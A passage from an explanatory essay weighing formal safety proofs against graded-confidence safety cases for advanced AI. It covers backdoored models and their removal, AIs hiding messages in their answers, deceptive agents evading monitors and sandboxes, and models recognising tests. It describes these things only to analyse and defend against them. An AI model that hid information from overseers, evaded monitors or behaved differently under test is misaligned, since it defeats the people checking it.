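- A few dangerous AIs might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them.

He gave each objection a less than even chance of being right. But if each of the three had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78 per cent. This is consistent with Karnofsky's claim, since a chance of success just above 10 per cent leaves almost 90 per cent for disaster. He said that he did not mean to make anyone relax, and that extra effort is most valuable when things could go either way. He compared society's safety measures to a bednet with gaping holes, and said that someone sleeping under it might still not get malaria.

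A more recent argument gives better grounds for hope because it addresses how much good behaviour success requires. Carlsmith points out that an AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. For example, only the coding agent's actual sessions affect its users' files. An AI could therefore be safe enough even if it would behave unsafely on some inputs it never meets, which would make it impossible to prove that it is safe on all inputs.

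Carlsmith also gives examples of people getting things right when they could not safely practise the dangerous case. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon. Nobody had a complete proof in either case, but Carlsmith knows his friend well, and the engineers knew a great deal about their spacecraft. The examples therefore show that people can succeed without proof much better than they show that people can succeed without good evidence. They are also easier than the case of an advanced AI, which may be trying to mislead the people who study it.

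### Whether anyone must understand the system

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that interpretability, the study of the algorithms and representations inside a neural network, is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He thus rejects another common claim, that nobody can make a system safe without understanding how it works inside. People already control corporations and large software systems without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts.

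Barak suspects the real workings of AI systems are messy. If so, a description simple enough for people to follow will leave out some of what the network does, and one that holds in 99.999 per cent of cases will be hard to follow. He thinks reliability matters more for safety than interpretability does. He still finds interpretability useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception, and he accepts he may be wrong about whether it is necessary.

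The comparison with corporations is a reason not to demand complete understanding, but a much weaker reason to go without assurance, because auditors, courts and tests produce a lot of evidence about what companies and programs do. For high-stakes uses, Barak himself would like developers to be able to ensure that an AI complies with its specification to any number of "nines", as in 99.999 per cent, and he says that nobody knows how to do this yet. His example of such reliability is commercial flight, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. The industry took decades to get there, and he doubts that AI developers will have as long. He also rejects the idea that AI safety will take care of itself.

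### Removing a fault without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, in some cases, people can be sure a system is rid of a hidden fault even if nobody can tell whether it had one.

They imagine that a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is 90 per cent accurate, but the company that built it has planted a backdoor. For every fraudulent return there is some tiny change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that makes the model pass it. Only the company can work out which change is needed, and it sells this service to tax evaders. Cryptography may even make the backdoor practically impossible to detect.

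Their solution is like washing one's hands, which removes any germs that are there, even though people can't see them, and does no harm if there are none. The mathematical version of the idea goes back to 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. A user wants 37 + 45 but doesn't know whether that is one of the questions the program gets wrong.

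1. She picks a random number, say 80.
2. She asks the program for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80, which are 17 and 65 modulo 100.
3. She asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, which is the right answer to her original question.

The random number cancels out. It also makes each question random, so the program has about an 85 per cent chance of answering each one correctly and about a 61 per cent chance of answering all three correctly. If she repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly get the right answer, though she never finds out whether the program would have got 37 + 45 wrong.

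Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the correct answer is $y = 2x + 1$, and an attacker has corrupted the model near $x = 5$, where it returns 100 instead of 11. The defender queries the model at two other points, $x = 7$ and $x = 8$, and gets 15 and 17. A straight line through those answers gives 11 at $x = 5$.

Real models have many inputs, so the defender chooses two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest. The defender must choose them so that each point alone is a random draw from all possible inputs. The attacker can't have corrupted many of those, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median answer, so that an occasional corrupted point does no damage. Using only points close to the input of interest would not work, because an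 attacker could corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

For such linear patterns, they prove that for any input the attacker picks, the corrected answer is close to the one a clean model would give, except with negligible probability. As the number of input variables grows, the number of questions stays the same but the possible error increases. They prove similar results for polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

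The proofs require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. They also require the correct answers to roughly follow the right kind of pattern and the inputs to follow a known distribution. The defender has to assume this about the world, and the guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is false. The defender doesn't need to assume anything about the model beyond its accuracy, so the attacker can make it as malicious as they like.

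These results are narrow. If the correct answers have no structure, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, and cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings preliminary and leave open whether suitable patterns are common in real data. A property such as "does not deceive its users" is far more complex than a linear relationship.

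Even so, the results show that a developer can secure a property without having any test that would reveal its absence. The tax authority never learns whether the company cheated, but it no longer needs to know. If the assumption about tax returns is right, the authority still has a verified reason to trust the cleaned answers, because it has a proof about the cleaning procedure. The theorem does not support trusting an uncleaned model.

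### One release and a hundred

A developer that takes a chance and avoids disaster may do it again, and so may its competitors. Small risks then compound over many releases, as they did over Yudkowsky's many rewrites. If each release carries an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred releases is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent, developers would have to reduce the risk of each release to about 1 in 10,000.

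The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. Carlsmith says that each new leap to more dangerous inputs is a fresh try that people have to get right, but that success on the first one can be meaningful evidence that the method works. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared safety method is completely reliable, and an even chance that it carries a 2 per cent risk per release. The risk of the first release is still 1 per cent. But the chance that all hundred go well is now

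$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.57$$

This is much better than 37 per cent, and after a hundred clean releases the chance that the method was the risky one would be only about 12 per cent. But the example assumes that the risk stays the same. If later systems are more capable, they may have more ways to cause harm and be harder to test safely, so a good record with earlier systems would be weaker evidence about the later ones.

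Relying on AI systems without verification is much harder to defend as a general policy than in a single case, because the policy succeeds only if every system has the property. This does not refute Carlsmith's claim about what success requires, since a hundred unproved systems could all be safe, and if they are, nobody comes to harm.

### The risk of holding back

The best argument for going ahead is that refusing to act is also dangerous. Carlsmith notes that people are now safe from superintelligent AI but lack its benefits, and he questions whether that can last. One of the benefits he cares about most is help with the transition to superintelligence. A well-directed superintelligence could help people design safer successors and could protect people against less careful developers. Without that help, people may be more likely to fail later.

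Suppose a developer's own release carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and that if it waits, there is a 5 per cent chance that a careless rival will cause one. If the release would prevent the rival's disaster, going ahead cuts the total risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If it would make no difference to the rival, going ahead raises the total to about 6 per cent. The developer therefore has to show that its own release would reduce the danger, not just that waiting is dangerous, and every developer in a race has an incentive to believe that its release would.

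The comparison also requires the developer to know roughly how risky its own system is. A developer that has not verified the system has little basis for the figure of 1 per cent, and if the true figure is 10 per cent, waiting is the better choice in both cases. The losses from delay can justify a lower standard of evidence, but the developer still needs some evidence of how risky the system is.

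Developers also have options between full release and doing nothing. Carlsmith describes getting many of the benefits from AIs that are not superintelligent agents, or using superintelligent agents only for limited work such as mathematical research. He would prefer people to get the benefits safely, but thinks they should accept giving up or delaying some of them if safety requires it.

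## The case against demanding proofs

The main critics of the demand for proofs see value in formal verification but think its advocates promise far more than it can deliver for advanced AI. Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes formal verification, and the people behind the guaranteed safe AI proposal offered him co-authorship. Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), expects formal verification to keep making cars and spacecraft safer. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, considers Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's critiques the two most substantive and replies to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

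### A proof concerns a model of the world

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Dickson points out that they proved nothing about the landing. A short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have stopped the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

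He concludes that people can prove things about systems of symbols but can only estimate what a machine will do in the physical world. Companies have spent millions on self-driving cars and use formal methods on parts of them, yet nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather developers spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

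Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that every model has flaws, but she replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without giving the exact temperature, and a safety proof often needs nothing more precise.

Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would require detailed data about its starting state, which nobody can collect. Ammann says that only models that predict a single future need such data. Developers can instead leave a quantity unspecified, as with the pedestrian in the earlier example, and have the verifier check every possible value.

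A model also does not have to include every small-scale process. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, but the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. She concedes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, which is one reason she also wants a runtime monitor to detect when the model is wrong.

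If the true disturbance in the earlier temperature example were 4 degrees per step instead of 1, the action the verifier approved could take the tank to 55 degrees, even though the proof contained no mistake.

In a comment below Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it laughable to claim that anyone can build sound approximations that are also informative enough to be useful. He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The second remark is unfair, because the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so it makes sense to have both. But he is right that most people take "guarantee" to mean something stronger.

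His first remark is harder to answer. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to other people's database servers, and one of those servers has an undiscovered bug. A model that leaves out the bug is unsound. Allowing for any possible bug would make the model sound, but the verifier would then have to block every program that uses the network. To be useful, a sound model must also be good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and for much of the world nobody knows how to build such a model.

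The objection therefore shows that no proof can establish by itself that a physical system is safe, but not that such proofs are worthless, since every other safety method also depends on assumptions about the world. Ammann argues that her approach at least makes its assumptions explicit, so that people can inspect them. This is a real advantage where engineers can measure how wrong a model might be, as they can with a lift cable, but a much smaller one where they can't.

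Dickson also asks how a customer, even with a flawless proof, would know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes, without a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication to tie the proof to the system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. But in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for the British research programme she now directs, she still lists this among the open challenges.

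### The specification may miss what matters

Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as wanting every machine that makes DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, scientists don't know what about 40 per cent of human RNA is, and the verifier would also have to do quantum chemistry. Dickson adds that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do damage.

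Omohundro replied, also below Ammann's article, that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That specification is far easier to write and meet. But the proof would provide no evidence that the approved sequences are harmless. The board would have to judge that from ordinary biological research, and scientists would have to wait for its approval before making any new sequence.

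Ammann suggests a more ambitious test for viruses. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone, so a verifier could pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could help the virus enter. The model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus can't infect people. Ammann accepts that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies, and that the larger system of defences she has in mind is too hard to build at present.

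Her test is a good reply to Dickson's claim about modelling because it avoids the need to simulate a whole body, but it is a weaker reply to the objection about specifications. Cholera bacteria make people ill with a toxin while staying outside their cells, and a plant virus could destroy a harvest without infecting anyone. A DNA machine could therefore meet the specification "makes no virus that can enter a human cell" and still produce something very harmful. Its designers could add rules for these cases, but they would need some reason to think they hadn't missed any others.

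Ammann also gives three general replies. Developers needn't specify everything people value, because it is often enough to specify states the system must never enter. They can use AI to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. And anyone who reads a written specification can criticise it, whereas it is hard to tell how written principles will affect the behaviour of a model trained on them.

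These replies work best when people can easily recognise the bad states, such as two trains on the same stretch of track, and work badly for a rule such as "does not manipulate people". Ammann says her approach is meant for AIs that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One reader asked her to sketch a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it.

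The answer came from another reader, who built on something in Ammann's article. She had considered an AI that hides messages in its work, and proposed that the verifier should require a proof that each solution is correct and also that it is the *only* correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline to answer, so it could convey at most one bit of information (a single yes-or-no choice) beyond the solution itself. A developer could also relax the rule and allow a limited choice. If an AI may choose freely among $k$ acceptable solutions, its choice conveys at most

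$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

so a choice among 1,024 plans gives it 10 bits to work with. The reader proposed to assume that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than $N$ bits, and to stop people from using the AI more than $N$ times.

This is clever, but the reader pointed out several gaps. Nobody knows a safe value for $N$. An AI might send extra information through its response time or energy use. It might also affect people through their physical surroundings, and ruling that out would need separate proofs. The method suits a task with one right answer, such as finding the smallest prime number above a million, but not a request for advice or an essay, which has a vast number of acceptable replies.

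Ammann thinks her approach fits subjects that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as the control of electricity grids and supply chains, and she considers it unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs guarantees when they discuss why they matter. He acknowledges that these are often different people.

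The objection succeeds against a general demand for proof, and the defenders have largely conceded this. If developers had to prove that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people, nobody could release one, because there is no specification of manipulation to prove it against. Some people might welcome that result, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had found a fault in the chatbots. The objection is much weaker against a demand for proof that a grid controller never overloads a line.

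### How "provable security" has failed

Critics can also point to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for decades and attackers have kept breaking schemes that were proved secure. Rabin's encryption scheme is a good example because its proof was correct. The public key is a large number $n$, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender squares it and keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. Anyone who knows the primes can find the square roots of that remainder, one of which is $m$. Rabin proved that for anyone else, finding such square roots is as hard as factoring $n$.

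Rivest's attack, in which the user decrypts a number of the attacker's choosing, works like this:

1. The attacker picks a random number $r$ and sends the user the remainder of $r^2$.
2. The user decrypts this and returns one of its square roots, $s$. There are usually four, and the user can't tell which one the attacker started with.
3. If $s$ is neither $r$ nor $-r$, then $s - r$ has a prime factor in common with $n$, and the attacker can easily work it out.

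If $n = 77$ and $r = 10$, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user returns 45, the attacker calculates $45 - 10 = 35$, finds that 35 and 77 share the factor 7, and has broken the key. The trick works for two of the four roots, so an attacker who fails can try again.

Rabin had shown that anyone who can find square roots can also factor, and Rivest's attacker gets the user to find the square roots. The proof that made the scheme look secure therefore also gives a way to break it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found another kind of attack that formal requirements can miss. He broke an early version of the widely used RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks.

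The signature scheme published in 2007 failed instead because its designers had missed an error in the proof.

Despite these cases, MIRI's Muehlhauser thought proofs give more precision than any other method and are useful alongside testing. A machine-checked proof would very probably have exposed the 2007 error. It would not have exposed Rivest's attack, because a checker can't verify that the theorem covers everything an attacker might do.

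Nobody seems to have measured how common faulty proofs are, so *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes from mathematicians. An editor of a journal that reviews new mathematics reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. A young mathematician spent three years correcting David Hilbert's mistakes for an edition of his collected papers, and she repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. Kornai's figure of one faulty paper in a million was a minimum, and these anecdotes suggest that the true rate is far higher.

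They also suggest that a theorem with a wrong proof is usually still true, presumably because mathematicians have good instincts about what is true. Relying on this in AI safety would be unwise, because attackers look for cases in which a security claim fails, and Hilbert's theorems have no such attackers. The 2007 scheme had a wrong proof and was also insecure.

This record is a good reason to distrust the label "provably safe", and it shows that developers shouldn't rely on a proof alone. But it doesn't justify preferring systems without proofs. Critics would first have to show that schemes with proofs fail at least as often as similar schemes without them, which a list of famous failures can't do.

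### The older dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had a similar argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people believe mathematical proofs because other mathematicians read them, discuss them, simplify them and use them in their own research, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a large program is correct is long and dull, and hardly anyone will read it, so they concluded that such proofs would never earn the same trust.

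James Fetzer made a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object that people can reason about with certainty, from a program running on a physical machine. The machine's behaviour depends on physical causes, so he thought only experience could show how it would behave. Dickson's point about the Mars lander is essentially the same.

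In his comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro claims that the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades, and he blames the attitude behind it for the insecure software that people use today. He offers no evidence that this one paper had so large an effect, and the amount of work that proofs require would by itself explain much of their neglect.

Later practice contradicted De Millo and his colleagues on one important point, because software now checks long proofs and nobody has to read every line. The American defence research agency DARPA used this kind of verification in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports that verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also reports that the work needed for a proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, which supports those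 who doubted the method would spread. AI may change this by writing the proofs.

No amount of practice could refute Fetzer, because tests like those on the helicopter are themselves experience. The tests did give an empirical reason to believe that proofs about code carry over well to the machines that run it, at least for the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The social process described in the 1979 paper is also still needed. People no longer need to read the proof, but somebody still has to read the specification and argue about whether it is the right one.

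### Guarantees that cover only short periods

Dickson says the best anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of an AI's behaviour "over short periods of time". A model's errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts. A guarantee that lasts only a few seconds seems of little use for a system that will run for years.

Ammann replies that a developer can keep verifying the system as it runs. One design pairs a capable main controller with a simple, cautious backup. The verifier checks only that, for the next step or two, the system will remain in a state from which the backup could still bring it to safety. It doesn't try to show that the main controller will always be safe.

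Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a wall at up to 4 metres per second, and its backup controller needs 4 metres to stop it. Once a second, the verifier checks whether the backup could still stop the robot in time if the main controller stayed in charge for one more second. At 10 metres from the wall it could, because the robot will still be at least 6 metres away afterwards. At 6 metres it might not, because another second could leave only 2 metres. The backup therefore takes over at once and stops the robot 2 metres from the wall.

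The verifier needs to check only one step at a time, not the whole journey. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can stop the robot in time. The robot starts in $R$, and the main controller may act only if the verifier has shown that the next state will also be in $R$. By induction, the robot stays in $R$ until the backup takes over, provided that the model is right at every step and the verifier finishes each check in time. Ammann notes that shorter steps make each check easier but leave less time to do it.

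This fully answers Dickson for systems like the robot, but it depends on having a backup that works. No controller can recall a virus that somebody has released, or a copy of an AI that has reached computers elsewhere. The method also works only if harm shows up soon. A program with a hidden flaw that will not matter until next year could pass every check this week. Short guarantees therefore help least with irreversible or slow disasters, which include some of the ones that worry people most.

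### Cost, rivals and false confidence

Demanding proofs could do harm even if they are possible. Developers and researchers have limited time, and working on formal models leaves them less of it for other safety work. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that software with explicit, verified rules will ever match machine learning at the tasks it does best. A company that restricts itself to verified software may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

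He also thinks that relying on AI "tools" that only answer questions would be unstable. Once someone releases such a tool, someone else can ask it which action would be best, connect the answer to a robot and run the process in a loop. Omohundro replied that this danger is why he wants verified protections around important infrastructure, particularly since models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm. That is a reasonable argument for protecting power stations, but it leaves open what a careful developer should do when its competitors release systems without proofs.

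Demanding proofs can also create false confidence. A manager who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" may cut the budget for testing it. Even a supporter of the approach commented below Ammann's article that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

Ammann replies that proofs should be used alongside other methods, as the original proposal also recommends. She adds that developers could reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost. A proof that outsiders can check could also help competitors or governments that distrust each other to keep an agreement.

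Later events give some evidence about the problem of rivals. In 2024 the government-funded British Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and that the programme would focus instead on making society more resilient.

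According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI advanced faster than the agency expected, disproving its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA cancelled its planned second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish. In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked to see a demonstration. ARIA's change of plan makes this programme less likely to provide one for a physical system soon.

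But rapid progress also made part of the programme easier. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained that ARIA had stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of verification because he would probably have turned down every applicant. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for the team went into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. Dickson had predicted that AI would help too late with what he considered the hard part, building models and specifications rather than finding proofs. That prediction is still open, since most of the clear progress so far has been in mathematics and coding.

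ARIA's experience is a single case, and the agency still believes in its method. But the case suggests that the people who most wanted a gatekeeper for every powerful AI no longer expect the world to adopt one in time, so a developer that waits for proofs may be the only one that does.

The portfolio argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks research on proofs is a waste of money, but it doesn't answer the objection to *demanding* them. If proofs are one layer of protection among several, a system whose other layers are strong enough might be fit to release without them. Ammann says she is arguing for serious investment in guaranteed safe AI, and most of her replies support only that.

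### Impossible, too expensive, or the wrong rule

Critics of proof make three claims: that proof is impossible, that it isn't worth the resources it takes, and that it shouldn't be a condition of releasing a system. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

Whether proof is possible depends on the property. Engineers have proved useful things about kernels and control systems, but no one has an agreed statement of "does not manipulate people" to prove, or is close to having one. Dickson denies only that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against the most serious threats, which is a narrower claim than the word "impossible" suggests. Whether anyone can prove much about the inside of a large neural network is a separate question. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that model weights are intractable, so her guarantees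 concern a world model instead.

Whether a proof is worth the effort depends on the project. It may be worth it for a small piece of software that protects a power station, because the code rarely changes and a single flaw could be disastrous. The same effort might be wasted on a world model that is out of date before anyone has finished it. If proofs took less effort, more of these projects would be worthwhile, but finding out whether a specification is the right one would be as hard as before.

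The last claim is about what a regulator or developer should insist on, and the other two don't settle it. Someone who thinks proofs are possible and well worth the money could still let a company release a system that has passed other demanding checks. Someone could also think proof is impossible for a superintelligent AI and insist on it anyway, as a way of saying that nobody should build one. Omohundro comes closest to arguing for requiring proof when he says that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, since a powerful AI will probably find every weakness. If he is right about a particular system, its developer should not release it. But how likely a system is to be unsafe depends on the system and on what else is known about it, so he would have to show this for each kind of system.

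## The view that graded confidence is the right standard

People who favour graded confidence want developers to show that a system is probably safe enough, and to show it with more confidence when a failure could do more harm. A developer needs less evidence to release a spelling checker than to release a system that could break into power stations. People who hold this view agree with Dalrymple and colleagues that the burden of proof lies with the developer, but they accept any good evidence, including formal proofs, tests, monitoring and knowledge of how the developer trained the system.

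### How the standard rises with the stakes

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit $B$ if it is safe and a loss $H$ if it isn't, and that the chance that it is unsafe is $p$. On average, releasing it is better than holding it back if

$$(1-p)B > pH, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the developer can go ahead when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10 per cent. If the loss would be a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million.

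A developer shouldn't choose these numbers alone, because it gets much of the benefit while other people bear most of the harm. One remedy is to set the limit in advance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit for a widely available AI system, under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

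### What a safety case contains

Engineers in many industries use a safety case to show they have met such a limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Safety regulation in industries such as energy and transport had mostly consisted of design rules. After a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, critics complained that these rules didn't make companies think through what could go wrong with their own systems.

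Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: its scope, the objective the system must meet, the argument that the system meets it, and the evidence. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Because the conclusion has to be about outcomes, a developer who has run the best available tests must also explain why a system that passes them is unlikely to cause serious harm.

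The argument usually has a top claim, such as "this release is safe enough", that depends on several sub-claims. Each sub-claim depends on evidence and assumptions. A defeater is a possibility that would undermine one of the claims if it turned out to be true.

An argument can easily leave out the reasoning that links its evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an early sketch of an AI safety argument in which test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The results might show only that the system failed the tasks its testers thought of. The safety argument also needs to give reasons to think those tasks cover the attacks that matter.

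*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, was among the first papers to apply the method to advanced AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute later built on it. The easiest argument for a developer to make is that its system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case like this, in which experts decide which abilities would be dangerous and the developer tests for them. Because users may find ways to get more out of the system after its release, the developer leaves a margin for one year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, and for some additional training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

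Developers of the most capable models can no longer rely on this argument for every danger. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the two models, which describes their tests and risks. OpenAI determined that both meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk policy. For models like these, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one.

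### A safety case for releasing a coding agent

Suppose that a developer wants to release a coding agent that is good enough at hacking to do serious damage. Its top claim is that, over the next six months, the chance that the agent seriously damages other people's computers is at most 1 in 10,000. The safety case might look like this in outline:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
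| The agent is unlikely to attempt an attack on its own | A million varied test tasks and three months of use by staff | The agent behaves in tests as it does in use | Staff find behaviour that never appeared in the tests |
| If it did attempt one, safeguards would stop it | Experts tried to break out of the sandbox, and a monitor caught 99 of 100 staged attacks | Real attempts would resemble the staged ones | A tester finds a way out of the sandbox |
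| Users can't easily direct it to attack | Hired testers spent weeks trying to get around its refusals | Attackers have about as much skill and time as the testers | Someone publishes a reliable way around the refusals |
| These claims will hold for six months | Forecasts of how far new tools will improve the agent | The developer won't retrain the agent | The agent passes a test of ability that it failed before release |

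(A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach.)

In this example, the agent can cause a disaster on its own only if it attempts an attack and the safeguards fail. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and the two are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. That would use up the whole limit, leaving no room for the risk of attacks by users.

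But the two might not be independent. An agent capable enough to hide its intentions from the testers might also know how to avoid the monitor. If the safeguards would fail half the time against such an agent, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 200. The staged attacks provide little evidence about that failure rate, since the people who wrote them weren't trying to hide anything in the way a deceptive agent would.

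Small doubts about sub-claims also compound, as small risks do over many releases. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in each of ten independent sub-claims should be only about 60 per cent confident that all ten are true.

Defining the scope of a safety claim is also difficult. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then state the conditions under which they claim it is safe. This is fairly easy for a lift. But a coding agent can install new tools, write programs that run after it has finished, and send work to other agents, and it isn't obvious which of these belong to the system. The stated conditions would also have to cover nearly anything a user might ask for. Long argues that safety engineering methods run into unsolved scientific problems about agents at this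 point.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents an argument with much the same structure in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on misalignment, or AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, makes eight main claims. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from unnoticed misalignment in particular contexts is low.

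Two further claims cover the possibility that a model is misaligned anyway. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is hidden and pervasive. This difference makes sense because a model that nobody suspects would have more chances to get past the safeguards. The last two claims are that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building in misalignment is low.

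The claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely depends on four kinds of evidence:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments with training processes that were designed to be adversarial
- the actual process used to train these models
- direct tests of the models' alignment

Anthropic says each of these alone supports a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it combines them to reach "very unlikely". This can be good reasoning. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that each of four independent findings is twice as likely for a well-behaved model as for a misaligned one. The findings reduce the odds of misalignment from 1:4 to 1:64, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. But the findings may share a flaw, such as an assumption that testers would have noticed severe misalignment. If there is a one in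 ten chance that such a flaw makes all four findings worthless, the probability falls only to about 4 per cent.

The report lists several possibilities that would weaken its case. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers build larger models, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find than expected.

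Anthropic has changed its risk estimate in response to evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November for Claude Mythos 5.2.

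Anthropic deserves credit for moving the rating in an unwelcome direction. But "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and for a catastrophe, whether the release is justified depends on which it is. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but complains more generally that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides about risk on "vibes". For biological threats, he wants the company to say what result would have crossed its threshold.

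### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

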